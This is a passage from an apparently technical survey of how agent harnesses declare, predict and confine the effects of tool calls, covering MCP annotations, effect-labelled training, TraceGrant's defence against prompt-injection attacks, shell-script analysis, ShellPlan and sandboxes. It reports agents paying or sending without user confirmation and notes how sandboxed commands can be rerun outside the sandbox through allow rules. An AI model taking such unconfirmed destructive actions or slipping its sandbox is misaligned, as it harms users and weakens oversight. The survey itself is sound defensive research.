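where Del contains the facts that the action makes false and Add those that it makes true. Moving a file from "drafts" to "sent" deletes one fact about the file's location and adds another. Every other fact stays as it was.

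The second ancestor, from programming languages, is the type-and-effect system, which Lucassen and Gifford described in 1988. An ordinary type describes the value an expression produces, such as a number. In a type-and-effect system, the annotation also lists the regions of memory that the expression may read or write. The compiler can then swap the order of two expressions if neither writes anything that the other reads or writes. Like the frame rule, the annotations let the compiler rely on what each expression touches without analyzing the two together.

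A STRIPS description gives the exact outcome of an action, while an effect type only limits what the outcome can be. An exact description is more useful to a policy, but a maker can give a correct limit without knowing the state in which the tool will run.

### Effect labels in EffectWorld

*Small agents should know what their tools do*, from October 2026, applies effect types to tool calls in EffectWorld, a simulated office assistant and online shop. Every tool has one of four effect classes, and each class implies a rule for the agent:

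| Class | Meaning | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| PURE | Computes from its arguments alone | Turn "next Friday" into a date | Don't call it for a value already known |
| READ | Looks at the state without changing it | List emails | Don't repeat it unless something has changed |
| WRITE | Makes a change that someone can correct later | Move a calendar event | First read what it will change |
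| DESTRUCTIVE | Makes a change that nobody can take back | Send an email, pay for an order | Propose it and wait for the user to confirm |

The line between the last two classes depends on consequences. Sending an email only adds a message to the mailbox, but it counts as DESTRUCTIVE because the recipients will have read it.

Each tool also has a flag for whether it is *idempotent*, meaning that calling it twice with the same arguments leaves the same state as calling it once. Moving an event to 3 p.m. is idempotent, but creating one is not. The flag is independent of the class. For example, cancelling an order is both destructive and idempotent.

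The maker of a tool declares its footprint, which is what the tool reads and writes, as patterns over the tool's arguments. The tool update_event reads and writes event:{event_id}, so a call that changes event 7 has the footprint event:7. The tool find_events reads event:*, where the wildcard * stands for any event. If an argument is unknown when a program analyses the call, the program puts a wildcard in its place.

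A *trace*, the record of an agent's calls and messages, is effect-safe if it meets three conditions:

1. Every destructive call follows a proposal that the user confirmed.
2. The agent repeats no write that is not idempotent.
3. The agent reads the relevant state before each write that changes it.

A program called the verifier checks these conditions by replaying the calls against the declarations, so it needs no human labels and no second model. Suppose that a user asks an agent to move the budget meeting to 3 p.m. and tell Ben by email:

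| Step | Declaration | The verifier's finding |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the budget meeting, which is event 7 | READ; reads event:* | Allowed |
| 2. Propose the move and the email; the user agrees | Not a tool call | Records the confirmation |
| 3. Move event 7 | WRITE, idempotent; reads and writes event:7 | Allowed, because step 1 read the event |
| 4. Email Ben | DESTRUCTIVE, not idempotent | Allowed, because the user confirmed it |
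| 5. Send Ben the same email again | DESTRUCTIVE, not idempotent | Breaks condition 2 |

Without step 5, the trace would be effect-safe. If the agent had skipped step 1 and guessed the event's number, step 3 would have broken condition 3. If it had skipped step 2, the email would have broken condition 1.

The verifier doesn't check whether a proposal was sensible. In the tests, a scripted user approves any proposal it recognises, even one to act on the wrong record, and the verifier counts the resulting call as confirmed.

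### What training on the labels achieved

The researchers used correct EffectWorld traces, mixed with public examples of tool use, to train several small open models. The main one, Qwen3-4B, has about 4 billion parameters. A task counts as a success only if the agent reaches the goal, changes nothing else and leaves an effect-safe trace.

| Test set | Tasks | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
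| Office tasks of the kinds used in training | 498 | 53% | 99% |
| Office tasks that include unseen kinds, with distracting extra tools | 775 | 52% | 81% |
| Online shop, never used in training | 547 | 74% | 83% |

The set in the second row mixes the nine kinds of task used in training with eight new kinds, so its large gain does not measure improvement on unseen kinds alone. Average success on the nine rose from 46% to about 99%. On the eight new kinds, it rose from 57% to between 58% and 64%, depending on the training data. When two contacts had the same name, for instance, the trained models never asked which one the user meant.

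Caution about effects transferred only partly from the familiar office tasks to the shop. Training removed the 94 destructive calls that the original model had made without confirmation in the office tasks. In the shop, however, the two main trained versions made 24 and 37 such calls, up from 7 for the original model. They paid without asking in 13 to 19 of the 28 purchase tasks. Three other small models also became less careful in the shop after training.

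The models had received the rules in words but not the tools' effect labels, so they probably learned to ask before using particular office tools. The researchers then added the labels to the descriptions and varied the office tools' names in a third of the EffectWorld examples. Unconfirmed calls in the shop fell from 24 to 19, which could be chance. Larger models may generalise better, but these results are no reason to rely on a model's caution when a harness could read the same label and ask the user itself.

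### Hints in the Model Context Protocol

Outside simulations, many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets servers offer tools to any compatible client, such as a harness. Model Context Protocol (2026), a post on the project's blog, explains four optional annotations that a server can attach to a tool:

| Annotation | Question | Value if omitted | What a client might do |
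|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | No | Skip the approval prompt if the answer is yes |
| destructiveHint | Can its changes destroy something, beyond adding to what exists? | Yes | Warn the user |
| idempotentHint | Is it safe to repeat the call with the same arguments? | No | Retry after a failure if the answer is yes |
| openWorldHint | Does it deal with outside parties or systems? | Yes | Treat its output as possibly untrustworthy |

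An omitted annotation defaults to the worst case, so a client that follows the defaults treats a tool with no annotations as destructive. Not all clients follow them strictly.

The annotations are advisory. A server can label a tool read-only and still delete files with it, so the specification requires clients to distrust the hints unless they trust the server. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for programmers, goes further and tells clients never to base decisions about tool use on hints from untrusted servers. That seems stricter than necessary for warnings. Believing a false destructive label leads at worst to an unneeded question for the user, whereas believing a false readOnlyHint can lead to lost files.

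The blog post recommends network controls or a sandbox when someone needs a guarantee. It adds that a tool's risk depends on the other tools in the session. For example, a tool that searches email may be harmless until the agent also has one that can send data to a stranger.

#### What tool makers actually declare

In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) counted how makers use the four fields and catalogued ways in which outside effects go wrong. In July 2026 they queried every remote server in the official MCP registry. About half responded with tools, 98,291 in all.

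At least one field appeared on 74.0% of the tools. But one publisher supplied 45.0% of the tools, and it fills in all four fields on everything it offers. Without that publisher, the share with at least one field falls to 52.8%.

Servers set the destructiveness label on 65.8% of tools, but it is meaningful only for a tool that can change its environment, and most of the tools with the label are also marked read-only. Only 12.9% of all tools have a destructiveness label that applies, and 3.1% are declared destructive. Leaving out the largest publisher hardly changes these two figures. The other 87% don't necessarily lack a label they need, because a read-only tool needs none.

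Trofimov and Novikov didn't call any of the tools, so the census doesn't show how many of the labels are true. It also leaves out tools that run on the user's machine.

### Scoring models by their effects

If makers don't declare effects, somebody else can try to observe them. In *CAREFUL-Bench*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) did this for the 128 functions in the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a common test in which models operate simulated services. They ran each function from many starting states and compared the state before and after. A function that never changed anything counted as a read, and the other 49 counted as writes. They labelled a write idempotent if repeating it immediately never changed anything further, and defined its footprint as the parts of the state it changed.

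Comparing states can't show whether a change is destructive, so two people and two language models judged that. Kovalenko and Redchych counted a write as destructive if any of the four judged it to be, which gave 24 destructive writes.

The leaderboard's score depends on the final state and the returned results, so it doesn't penalize a model for deleting a file and recreating it. Kovalenko and Redchych added a stricter score, under which a conversation also fails if the model makes a destructive call that the reference solution doesn't need, or duplicates a write that is not idempotent. The ranking of eleven open models barely changed, though some of the gaps between models changed. On the basic set of 200 conversations, the leading open model, Llama-xLAM-2-8B, fell from 77.0% to 62.5%, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 fell from 71.5% to 69.0% and overtook it. Unneeded destructive calls were especially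 common when the right function was missing and the model used a destructive one instead.

They also put the effect labels into the function descriptions, using MCP's terms, but didn't instruct the models to use them. This made no measurable difference to any of the eight models tested. In another condition, a scripted user answered when a model asked for permission. Of the 712 conversations that required a destructive call, no model completed more than 6 with every such call confirmed. The users had already requested these actions, so it was often reasonable not to ask again. But a policy that requires confirmation evidently can't rely on the model to ask for it unprompted.

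### Contracts learned from documentation and traces

Running a function thousands of times is practical in a simulator, but not for a tool that moves money. In *Contract2Tool*, Babu and Iyer (2026) instead had language models write STRIPS-like contracts from the available evidence about a tool. Each contract lists the facts the tool requires, the facts it produces, its risk level and, optionally, its cost. A filter then uses the contracts to show the agent only the tool its current step needs.

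Contracts written from documentation alone had gaps. The documentation might describe a calendar search as returning a list of events, while the next tool requires an event identifier. If the search's contract doesn't list that identifier as a product, the filter never offers the next tool. When Claude Opus 4.8 wrote contracts from documentation, the filter offered the right tool at 84.1% of steps. With records of the state before and after successful calls, the figure was 100%.

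Four models then attempted 102 office tasks with 100 tools available:

| Tools shown to the agent | Tasks completed | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 77.5% | 26,172 |
| One per step, by hand-written contracts | 99.0% | 2,532 |
| One per step, by learned contracts | 98.0% | 2,528 |

The learned contracts therefore did nearly as well as the hand-written ones, though under favourable conditions. The tools were synthetic, their outputs were mocked, and the records came mainly from correct runs of the benchmark's own tasks. A real log may never include the rare case in which a tool does harm.

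The result also concerns choosing the right tool rather than preventing damage. When the models that wrote contracts had the documentation, they got the risk level right only 67% of the time on average. Babu and Iyer recommend that people review the contracts of high-risk tools, partly because risk depends on what the user intends and what the organisation allows.

### Limits declared for one task

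A tool's label doesn't determine whether a particular user wants a particular effect. In Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGrant*, a model therefore writes a contract for each task, using the user's request and the tools' schemas, before the agent reads anything from outside. Suppose that the user asks the agent to find a project's owner and send that person a report. The contract has four parts:

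| Part | In this task |
|---|---|
| Permission | The agent may send this report once |
| Obligation | It must look up the owner before sending |
| Evidence | The recipient must come from the project's "owner" field |
| Completion | The email service must confirm that it sent the report to that recipient |

Ordinary code checks that the contract is consistent and then compares each proposed effect with it. The lookup may supply the missing address, but text planted in its result can't add a second recipient or a payment. TraceGrant requires the kind of evidence the contract specifies only for arguments that determine whom or what an effect reaches, such as a recipient or an amount, and not for content such as the body of a message. After the call, the code also checks what the tool reports, so a failed email doesn't count as a completed task.

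Liao and colleagues tested the system on AgentDojo and on a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, with the same model in both columns:

| | No defence | TraceGrant |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: successful attacks, of 949 | 9.64% | 0% |
| AgentDojo: user's task completed during an attack | 73.10% | 77.32% |
| AgentDojo: user's task completed without an attack | 85.28% | 80.71% |
| Agent Security Bench: successful attacks, of 400 | 85.00% | 0% |
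| Agent Security Bench: user's task completed during an attack | 42.00% | 83.00% |
| Agent Security Bench: user's task completed without an attack | 84.00% | 80.50% |

Tasks took 32% longer on AgentDojo and 41% longer on the other benchmark. The zero for AgentDojo also looks more impressive than it is when compared with Sapien's results on the same 949 attacks, because Sapien's test assumed that the attacker already controlled the agent, whereas the undefended model here resisted more than 90% of the attacks by itself. In a better test of the checks, Liao and colleagues submitted 82 forbidden actions directly to them. TraceGrant rejected all 82, while a version without the checks during the run authorised 88.6%.

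When the attackers knew how the defence worked, 2 of 100 attacks succeeded. In both, they had altered a document the user had told the agent to follow, so the false details came from the approved source. In one, the contract also had no evidence rule for an optional argument that determined where the money went. Liao and colleagues had earlier compared 97 generated contracts with human-written ones and found none that was too permissive, though the people who wrote them had presumably overlooked the same kind of argument.

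### When a declaration is wrong

A label can be false because the maker lied, misunderstood the tool, or changed the tool and forgot to update the label. A policy that relies on the label then misses any effect the label omits, and blocks calls unnecessarily if the label lists an effect the tool doesn't have.

Observation can expose some false labels but miss others. In the simulators that Kovalenko and Redchych used, contacting customer support changes nothing, so comparing states before and after the call would classify it as a read, even though in real life a member of staff receives the message. Similarly, a function that behaved idempotently in every state they sampled might not do so in another.

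Honest makers may also disagree about what a label means. The four annotators, two people and two language models, all agreed on 38 of the 49 writes. Both people labelled overwriting a file's contents as not destructive, while both models labelled it as destructive. Two toolmakers who disagreed in this way would label identical tools differently, and a user's rule about destructive tools would cover only one of the tools.

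### When the effect depends on the state

A label that is the same in every state doesn't close the policy gap, even if the label is true. "Delete everything under ./build" would be labeled destructive in all four states, so the user would have to approve every routine rebuild.

The fault can appear in a single flag that marks a command as idempotent or not, because the right value can depend on the argument. Kovalenko and Redchych found that the command for changing folder is idempotent when its argument is the name of a subfolder, because the second attempt fails, but not when the argument is "..", which moves up one level each time.

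#### Conditional effects

Planning languages that followed STRIPS allow *conditional effects*. A declaration then consists of pairs (φᵢ, eᵢ), where φᵢ is a condition on the state and eᵢ is what happens if the condition holds. For the delete tool, the maker could declare that the call removes replaceable files if the path leads to the project's main build folder, and that it may destroy irreplaceable ones otherwise. With the project in /home/ana/shop, the harness would evaluate the declaration as follows:

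| State | Where ./build leads | Declared effect | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ₁ | /home/ana/shop/build | Removes replaceable files | Yes |
| σ₂ | /home/ana/shop/labels/build | May destroy irreplaceable files | Yes |
| σ₃ | /srv/team/build | May destroy irreplaceable files | Yes |
| σ₄ | /home/ana/shop/build | Removes replaceable files | No |

The condition separates the first three states, which no fixed label could do. It fails in σ₄ because the location is right but the contents have changed. A better condition would require every file in the folder to appear in the compiler's list of output, and the harness would have to test this at the moment of deletion. Each gain in precision therefore requires the maker to foresee another relevant fact and the harness to look it up in time.

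*SecureGARD* (Xiong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records which states each kind of action requires, establishes, invalidates or observes. If the harness doesn't yet have a fact that an action requires, the system makes the action wait while the agent tries to establish the fact, instead of refusing the action outright. After a successful call, the system updates its facts by the STRIPS formula, with an extra term for what the call observed. These updates come only from the agent's own calls, so a fact can go stale if another program changes the folder, as in σ₄.

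The MCP working group on annotations is considering whether servers should evaluate some hints when the call runs instead of fixing them in advance. A July 2026 revision of the protocol reduces the problem differently, by removing the protocol's built-in sessions and suggesting that a server give the model an explicit handle for any state the server keeps (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The model passes this handle back as an argument, so a rule can at least depend on which shopping cart or open file a call concerns, although the contents may still have changed.

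#### Wildcard footprints

The alternative is to declare everything that the call might touch in any state. If fp(c, σ) is what the call c actually touches in σ, the declared footprint F(c) is safe if

fp(c, σ) ⊆ F(c) for every σ.

A policy that refuses any call whose F(c) includes a protected resource will then never miss a case, but it will also refuse some harmless calls. Suppose a calendar has 30 events and the user has protected one. If a call is already known to change event 7, the harness can compare event:7 with the protected event. If the number will come from an earlier call that hasn't run yet, the footprint is event:*, and the policy refuses the change even though 29 of the 30 events are unprotected. Wildcards also prevent two calls from running at the same time if either might write what the other uses.

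Conditional effects lose precision in the same way when the harness can't test a condition. It has to treat every listed effect as possible, so the delete tool's declared effect is again "may destroy irreplaceable files" in every state.

A wide footprint is safe when a policy forbids writes, but it can make a policy too lenient when the policy requires a read. In EffectWorld, find_events reads event:*. If the verifier compared only the patterns, a search for Tuesday's events would count as having read Wednesday's, and the agent could change a Wednesday event it had never seen. When the verifier checks a required read, the footprint should include only the events the search returned.

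Declared effects lose the most precision for the shell. Because a shell tool can run any command, a safe footprint for it has to include everything the user's account can read, change or contact. A policy written over that declaration can only allow every shell command or refuse them all.

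## Effects worked out before the call runs

A declaration for a shell tool has to cover every possible command, but a harness about to run one command needs only that command's effects. Researchers have tried to work out these effects in advance by analysing shell scripts or the code of tools, and by accepting only commands simple enough to check fully. Others do a trial run of the call or have a model predict the result. Rice's theorem (1953) limits all of these methods.

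### Rice's theorem

The theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published that year, concerns properties of what a program computes, not of how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether the program has it. The theorem covers effects if the changes a program makes count as part of its result.

A script that deletes a file shows why. For any program P that only calculates and changes no files, one can write a script that runs P and then deletes report.txt. The script deletes the file if and only if P finishes. A procedure that could always determine whether a script deletes the file could therefore determine whether P finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for every program.

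This rules out an exact answer for every program, but a harness can settle for less:

- It can use a cautious approximation, which lists every effect that might occur and perhaps some that can't.
- It can accept only a restricted language, in which nobody can write the troublesome programs.
- It can answer "don't know" for some programs and ask the user.

To make the first option precise, let S be the set of states that the harness considers possible, and let Pred(c, S) be the set of effects that it predicts as possible for the call c. The prediction is cautious if

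eff(c, σ) ∈ Pred(c, S) for every σ ∈ S.

If Pred(c, S) contains no forbidden effect, the harness can permit the call, and nothing forbidden will happen as long as the actual state is in S. As with a wildcard footprint, the harness will refuse some harmless calls. The extreme case is the answer "don't know", where Pred(c, S) contains every effect.

*Abstract interpretation* is a general theory for computing such approximations. A typical application computes the range of values a variable may take, without fully running the program. According to *Combining static analysis and dynamic symbolic execution in a toolchain to detect fault injection vulnerabilities* (2023), implementations tend to handle programs of realistic size but lose some precision.

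### Following a script through unknown values

Narsipur's *Statically Analyzing Shell Scripts and Their Effects in Context* describes Shseer, a system that looks for dangerous effects in shell scripts before they run. It uses *symbolic execution*, which steps through a program with symbols in place of unknown values and records what must be true of the symbols on each execution path. Shseer's specifications for common file commands pair a precondition with an effect. The specification for deletion, for instance, describes what happens if the given file path leads to a file, a folder or nothing.

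On the script behind the Steam disaster, the analysis goes roughly as follows:

1. Nobody knows how the user will start the script, so a symbol x stands for the script's location.
2. The script tries to change to a folder derived from x. The specification requires that folder to exist. Nothing settles whether it does, so Shseer follows both possibilities.
3. On the path where the change fails, STEAMROOT is empty, so the later deletion covers everything under the root directory.
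4. A constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions, finds that this path can occur, so Shseer reports the bug.

The condition in the repaired script rules out the dangerous path, so this kind of analysis can tell the two scripts apart, which ShellCheck could not do.

Lazarek, Narsipur and colleagues built a newer system called SaSh and tested it on 61 real scripts with 116 documented bugs. SaSh found 115 of the bugs, 97 of them within a second, and raised no false alarms about them when run on the repaired scripts. ShellCheck gave a relevant warning for 42. When the researchers rewrote the scripts containing those 42 bugs, changing the code but not what it did, SaSh still found all 42 and ShellCheck found none.

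The kinds of bug that SaSh looks for came from the researchers' review of the same scripts, which probably helped its score. But SaSh found 70 new bugs in 44 open-source projects, and the maintainers had accepted 27 fixes by the time of writing. The one bug it missed was in a Debian installation script, which deleted the folder that the user had named when asked only to print a list of packages. Deleting a folder that the user names is often what the user wants, so SaSh doesn't warn about it.

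#### Why finding bugs is not enough for permission

Narsipur calls Shseer a bug finder, not a verification tool. The difference matters most for commands without a specification, such as a program written for one project. The only sound assumption is that such a command could do anything, but this would produce warnings about most real scripts. Shseer may instead treat the command as having no effect on the file system, and SaSh gives every unknown command an empty specification. Both systems follow most loops for only a few iterations. Shseer never treats an unknown value as an option, although a wildcard can expand to one.

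These assumptions suit a programmer who wants a short list of probable mistakes. A harness that used the same analysis to permit calls would approve any unknown program, including one the agent had just written. To be cautious, it would have to assume the opposite and ask the user about every script that runs an unknown program.

### Learning what commands do by running them

Somebody also has to supply the specifications. The SaSh researchers wrote theirs by hand, which is slow work when each combination of options may behave differently. Caruca, the system from October 2025 that Lamprou and colleagues describe, produces specifications automatically:

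1. A language model, GPT-4o, reads the command's manual page and writes a structured list of its options and arguments, with the type of each.
2. Caruca generates valid command lines from the list. It pairs each with several file systems, in which a path may lead to a file, an empty folder, a folder with something in it, or nothing.
3. It runs every pair in an isolated copy of the machine's files. It records relevant *system calls*, the requests that a program makes to the kernel, and compares the files before and after.
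4. Fixed rules turn the records into specifications. The starting conditions become the precondition, and the observed changes become the effect.

The model is used only in step 1. Its errors can leave out an option or misclassify an argument, but the recorded effects come from real runs. The list had no errors for 116 of 120 commands.

Caruca produced correct specifications for 59 of the 60 commands that had hand-written ones for comparison. It failed on git, whose behaviour depends on whether a repository is present, and Caruca's file systems don't include one. Most of the hand-written specifications came from systems that make scripts run faster, which need to know, for example, whether a command can process parts of its input separately. Only 18 of the 93 came from Shseer, though Caruca got all 18 right.

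Coverage is harder to judge. Lamprou and colleagues collected 666,468 uses of commands from scripts on GitHub and checked how many Caruca had tried. The answer depends on which differences one ignores:

| A use counts as tried if Caruca ran | Share of uses |
|---|---|
| The same command line | 10.0% |
| One that differs only in the order of options, or in paths and numbers of the same kind | 18.4% |
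| One that may also differ in other text, for commands that only print or filter text | 35.4% |
| One that may also differ in other text, for any command | 94.9% |
| One that may also have a different number of arguments | 97.8% |

Ignoring the path is reasonable, because deletion works the same way on one ordinary file as on another. The step from 35.4% to 94.9% is less secure because, as the researchers point out, some commands take another command as an argument, and their effect depends entirely on that argument's text. The headline figure of 97.8% includes such cases.

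The work has to be done only once for each version of a command. With at most two options at a time, which covers over 99% of the uses on GitHub, 103 of 120 commands took less than an hour each. The file systems contain no symbolic links, so the resulting specification for deletion doesn't distinguish between removing a link and removing what it points to.

### Analysing the code of a tool

If a tool's code is available, a program can look for the tool's effects in the code instead of observing them when the tool runs. Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, built a prototype that does this for tools written in Rust. It traces how data flows from the start of a tool to every library function that writes a file or contacts the network, and produces a summary called a *synopsis*.

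In their example, a tool is described as writing text to a file, but its code also sends usage statistics, including the length of the text, to a server. The synopsis lists both the file write and the network write, so a harness can refuse the tool when the user is working on confidential code. Unlike the declarations described earlier, the synopsis doesn't depend on the tool maker's honesty. If the tool runs on someone else's server, though, the harness also needs proof that the server is running the code that the researchers' program analysed.

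The synopsis is coarse because it has to cover every run. The file path is passed as an argument, so the analysis must assume that the tool could write anywhere. A policy that allows writes only in the project folder would block the tool even when the actual path is in that folder.

Adam and colleagues therefore add a check at run time. The tool's developer wraps each file or network operation in a small function that receives the user's current policy and refuses operations outside it. A second pass of the analysis confirms that the developer wrapped every such operation and that no code alters the policy before it reaches the wrapper. The harness can then permit the tool, because the wrapper will block a write to the wrong folder once the path is known.

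They compared four arrangements in three programming scenarios, such as publishing a project whose settings file might contain a secret key. Each scenario had a version in which the agent did what the user intended and one with an unwanted effect:

| Protection | Intended versions allowed, of 3 | Unwanted effects blocked, of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 |
| One sandbox with fixed rules | 2 | 1 |
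| Code analysis alone | 2 | 3 |
| Code analysis with run-time checks | 3 | 3 |

The researchers chose the scenarios and supplied the right policy for each, so the table illustrates the design but can't show how often it would succeed. The analysis also stops where the Rust code calls something external, such as a shell command, a database or a web service. Many tools are written in Python or JavaScript, and Adam and colleagues expect more false refusals for those languages.

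### Running only what was checked

A checker and a shell can parse the same command differently, so a harness may approve one action and run another. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) addresses this with ShellPlan, which translates the command once into a structured plan, checks the plan, and starts the programs in it directly, without passing the command to a shell.

ShellPlan accepts only part of Bash. It allows pipes, variables and many wildcards, and passes anything it can't translate to the user. For 20 common utilities, it lists the options and arguments each may receive and rejects all others. It checks these in the plan and again after expansion, when the actual words are known.

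Li proved that every program ShellPlan starts is either a step of the approved plan or one of a few fixed checking commands. For plans that use only the 20 utilities, Li also proved a limit on which files they can write. The second proof assumes that the utilities behave as specified and that the programs and settings outside the project are trustworthy.

The limit does not cover programs that run a project's own code. Rice's theorem, which the restricted shell language avoids, applies again when a command starts a program written in an unrestricted language. In recorded sessions of coding agents, ShellPlan accepted 398 commands under a policy that allowed the test program pytest. Excluding routine updates to git's index file, 44 of these commands had effects that the reference policy forbade, and all 44 ran pytest.

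#### The cost in finished tasks

Li gave ten models the same ten harmless tasks. Six were ordinary development tasks, and four deliberately asked for shell features that ShellPlan doesn't support. Nobody was available to approve a refused command, so the agent had to find another way.

| Models | Tasks finished without a guard | Tasks finished with ShellPlan |
|---|---|---|
| Six frontier models | 60 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
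| Four smaller models | 33 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| All ten | 93 of 100 | 74 of 100 |

The frontier models finished all their ordinary tasks and usually rewrote a refused command in a form that ShellPlan accepted, which the smaller models often failed to do. Of the 19 tasks lost overall, 15 asked for unsupported features, so the loss in everyday work might be smaller. In the same experiment, none of 90 attacks succeeded against ShellPlan, while 62 succeeded without a guard. The checks typically took about a millisecond per task.

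ShellPlan did less well on recorded sessions, where it accepted 343 of 564 steps that only read files. In one group of 12 sessions it accepted none of 108, because every command began by changing directory and ShellPlan doesn't track the working directory. That omission and a missing specification for a program that numbers lines caused 90% of the refusals, so an extended version could accept many more commands.

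### Dry runs

In a *dry run*, a tool reports what it would change without changing it. The tool's own code produces the report from the current state, so the harness needs neither a specification nor an analysis.

Pan and Hou (2026), in *Agent-First Tool APIs*, describe a business system in which 25 of 85 tools offer such a preview. Suppose an agent asks for a repair ticket for "the downtown branch". The preview returns the branch the name matched, the employee who would get the job, and a request for confirmation. The person approving the call can therefore see what the names refer to, which the call text alone would not show.

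In a test with 50 tasks, the same model completed 44 with these tools and 32 with conventional ones. The new tools also accepted descriptions in place of exact identifiers and gave more helpful error messages, so the test doesn't isolate the benefit of previews. It also doesn't measure how often a preview matches what the tool then does, which is the accuracy a policy would need.

A preview can differ from the real operation because the two may run different code, as with the rehearsed deletions in find. A preview may also have its own effects, since looking up the branch sends a request to whoever runs the service.

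### Predictions by language models

A language model can guess the outcome of a command that has no specification and no dry run. In *ShIOEnv*, Ragsdale and Boppana (2025) measured how accurate such guesses are. The paper's main application is decoy computers, which must give intruders believable answers without running the intruders' commands.

In one experiment, 357 command lines from intruders' logs were run on a test machine, and several systems then predicted the printed output, the error status and the changes to the machine. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini received a description of the machine along with each command. CodeT5, a small model with 220 million parameters, was first trained on 500,000 commands and their recorded results. Cowrie, an existing decoy, follows hand-written rules.

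| Predictor | Everything correct | Overlap between predicted and actual changes |
|---|---|---|
| Cowrie | 16.5% | 24.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 17.1% | 16.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 24.7% | 57.0% |
| CodeT5, after training | 45.7% | 57.8% |

The second column ignores differences in spacing and in particular numbers, but otherwise one wrong word in the output counts as a failure. The last column is closer to what an effect policy needs. If A is the set of predicted changes and B the set of actual ones, the overlap is

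|A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

so both a missed change and an invented one lower it. Even the best predictor in the table scored under 60%. Training only on commands in which most of the arguments affected the result raised CodeT5's overlap to 63.1%.

All these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and current ones would probably do better. A higher average still wouldn't make the predictions cautious in the sense defined above, because the list of predicted effects could still be incomplete. A harness could reasonably ask the user an extra question because of a model's prediction. Skipping a question because of one is riskier, since a deletion the model missed would look the same to the harness as a harmless command.

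### What the harness knows about the state

Some calls are hard to predict even though their code is trivial. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent an exact analysis of "delete everything under ./build", which would show that the call removes whatever is in the folder that ./build resolves to. But to apply a policy, the harness has to determine which folder that is and what it contains.

In the notation above, the harness has to make S smaller. If it knows nothing about the state, S contains σ₁, σ₂ and σ₃, and the prediction has to include losing the artwork and the team's files. Reading the working directory rules out σ₂, resolving the path rules out σ₃, and listing the folder shows whether its files are replaceable. Shseer can work this way because it accepts either an arbitrary starting state or the machine's current one. The prediction can still be wrong if the state changes afterwards, as in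 σ₄.

A harness can also make S too small without anyone noticing. If it relied on Caruca's specifications, for example, it would in effect treat every machine as if it were like the one in the test runs. Its prediction could then be wrong even if it followed correctly from S, because S didn't include the actual state.

Reading more of the state is often easy on the user's own machine but may be impossible for a remote service. For example, the harness can check whether a refund would be the second for the same order only if the shop provides a way to read its records. Otherwise, S has to include both possibilities, and a policy against double refunds has to refuse the call or leave the decision to somebody who can check.

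## Effects confined or held back while the call runs

The harness doesn't have to predict a call's effects if something can limit them while the call runs. The operating system is well placed to do this, because a program has to go through the kernel to open a file or contact another machine. By then the shell has expanded the arguments and any script has computed its file names, so the kernel receives a specific request. It can refuse requests that fall outside a fixed boundary, or let changes appear to succeed without altering the real files.

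### What a sandbox limits

A *sandbox* is a limit that the operating system enforces on what a process can reach. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describes the one in Claude Code, which is off until the user turns it on. With the default settings, a sandboxed shell command has this access:

| Kind of access | Default limit |
|---|---|
| Writing files | The working directory, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added, except for certain protected files |
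| Reading files | Most of the machine, including private keys |
| Contacting other machines | Only through a proxy (a program that relays connections), which checks each host against a list that starts empty |
| Environment variables | Everything that Claude Code itself has, including any secrets |

The processes that a command starts inherit its limits. If a build that the model runs starts a script that tries to empty a folder elsewhere on the disk, the kernel blocks the deletion. A rule about the text of the build command could not have blocked only that deletion. Anthropic notes that the boundary holds "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests". For this reason, Claude Code has a mode that runs most sandboxed commands without asking the user.

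In the example of "delete everything under ./build", the sandbox protects the team's shared files in σ₃ because the link leads out of the working directory. It does not protect the artwork in σ₂ or the release in σ₄, because the agent may write to the folders that contain them.

Several things run outside the sandbox. Claude Code's built-in file and web tools follow permission rules instead, so a setting that keeps sandboxed commands from reading a folder doesn't stop the Read tool. MCP servers on the user's machine run with the user's full access, as do commands the user has set to run at fixed points in a session. Users can also exempt shell commands from the sandbox, but Claude Code recognises these by their text, which brings back some of the weaknesses of text rules. To put everything behind one boundary, a user has to run the whole harness in a container or a virtual machine.

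If a command fails in the sandbox, the model can also try to rerun it outside, and in manual mode the user normally has to approve. But if an existing allow rule matches the command, it reruns without a prompt. A user who allowed a command assuming the sandbox would contain it may therefore have allowed more than they intended. Administrators can turn these reruns off. They can also prevent Claude Code from starting if the sandbox is unavailable. By default, it runs without one.

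The sandbox can let a command use a secret without reading it. If the user *masks* a password in an environment variable, the command receives a placeholder, and the proxy substitutes the real password in requests to approved hosts. A program that prints its environment variables would reveal only the placeholder.

### Too strict and too loose

Zhong and colleagues found that sandboxes blocked test suites, project builds and access to graphics processors. Harnesses then offer to run the failed command without the sandbox, and after enough of these offers some users turn the sandbox off entirely. Anthropic's list of software incompatible with sandboxing includes Docker and most programs that connect to databases.

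Inside the boundary, the same sandboxes let agents delete project files and leak credentials. Only 42% of the harmful cases in the study of public reports involved files outside the project, so a boundary around the project would not have stopped most of the rest. A smaller boundary would protect more files but block more work. It would not help in the build example, because a routine rebuild and the loss of the release are both deletions in the same folder.

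Existing mechanisms also make it hard to change what a process can reach during a task. Docker and Bubblewrap, which Claude Code uses for its Linux sandbox, fix these limits when the process starts. Landlock, a Linux mechanism that Codex and Cursor use, can tighten the limits on a running process but not relax them. None of the three can pause a program when it tries to access an unexpected file and wait for the user to decide.

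### How YoloFS stages changes

YoloFS, the file system that Zhong and colleagues built, sits between the agent's commands and the real files. It relies mainly on *staging*, which means holding changes aside so that someone can inspect them before they become final. A session goes as follows:

1. The agent runs a shell command. Nobody has to approve the command's text. YoloFS serves as the root of the file system for the command and everything it starts, so even a full path goes through it.
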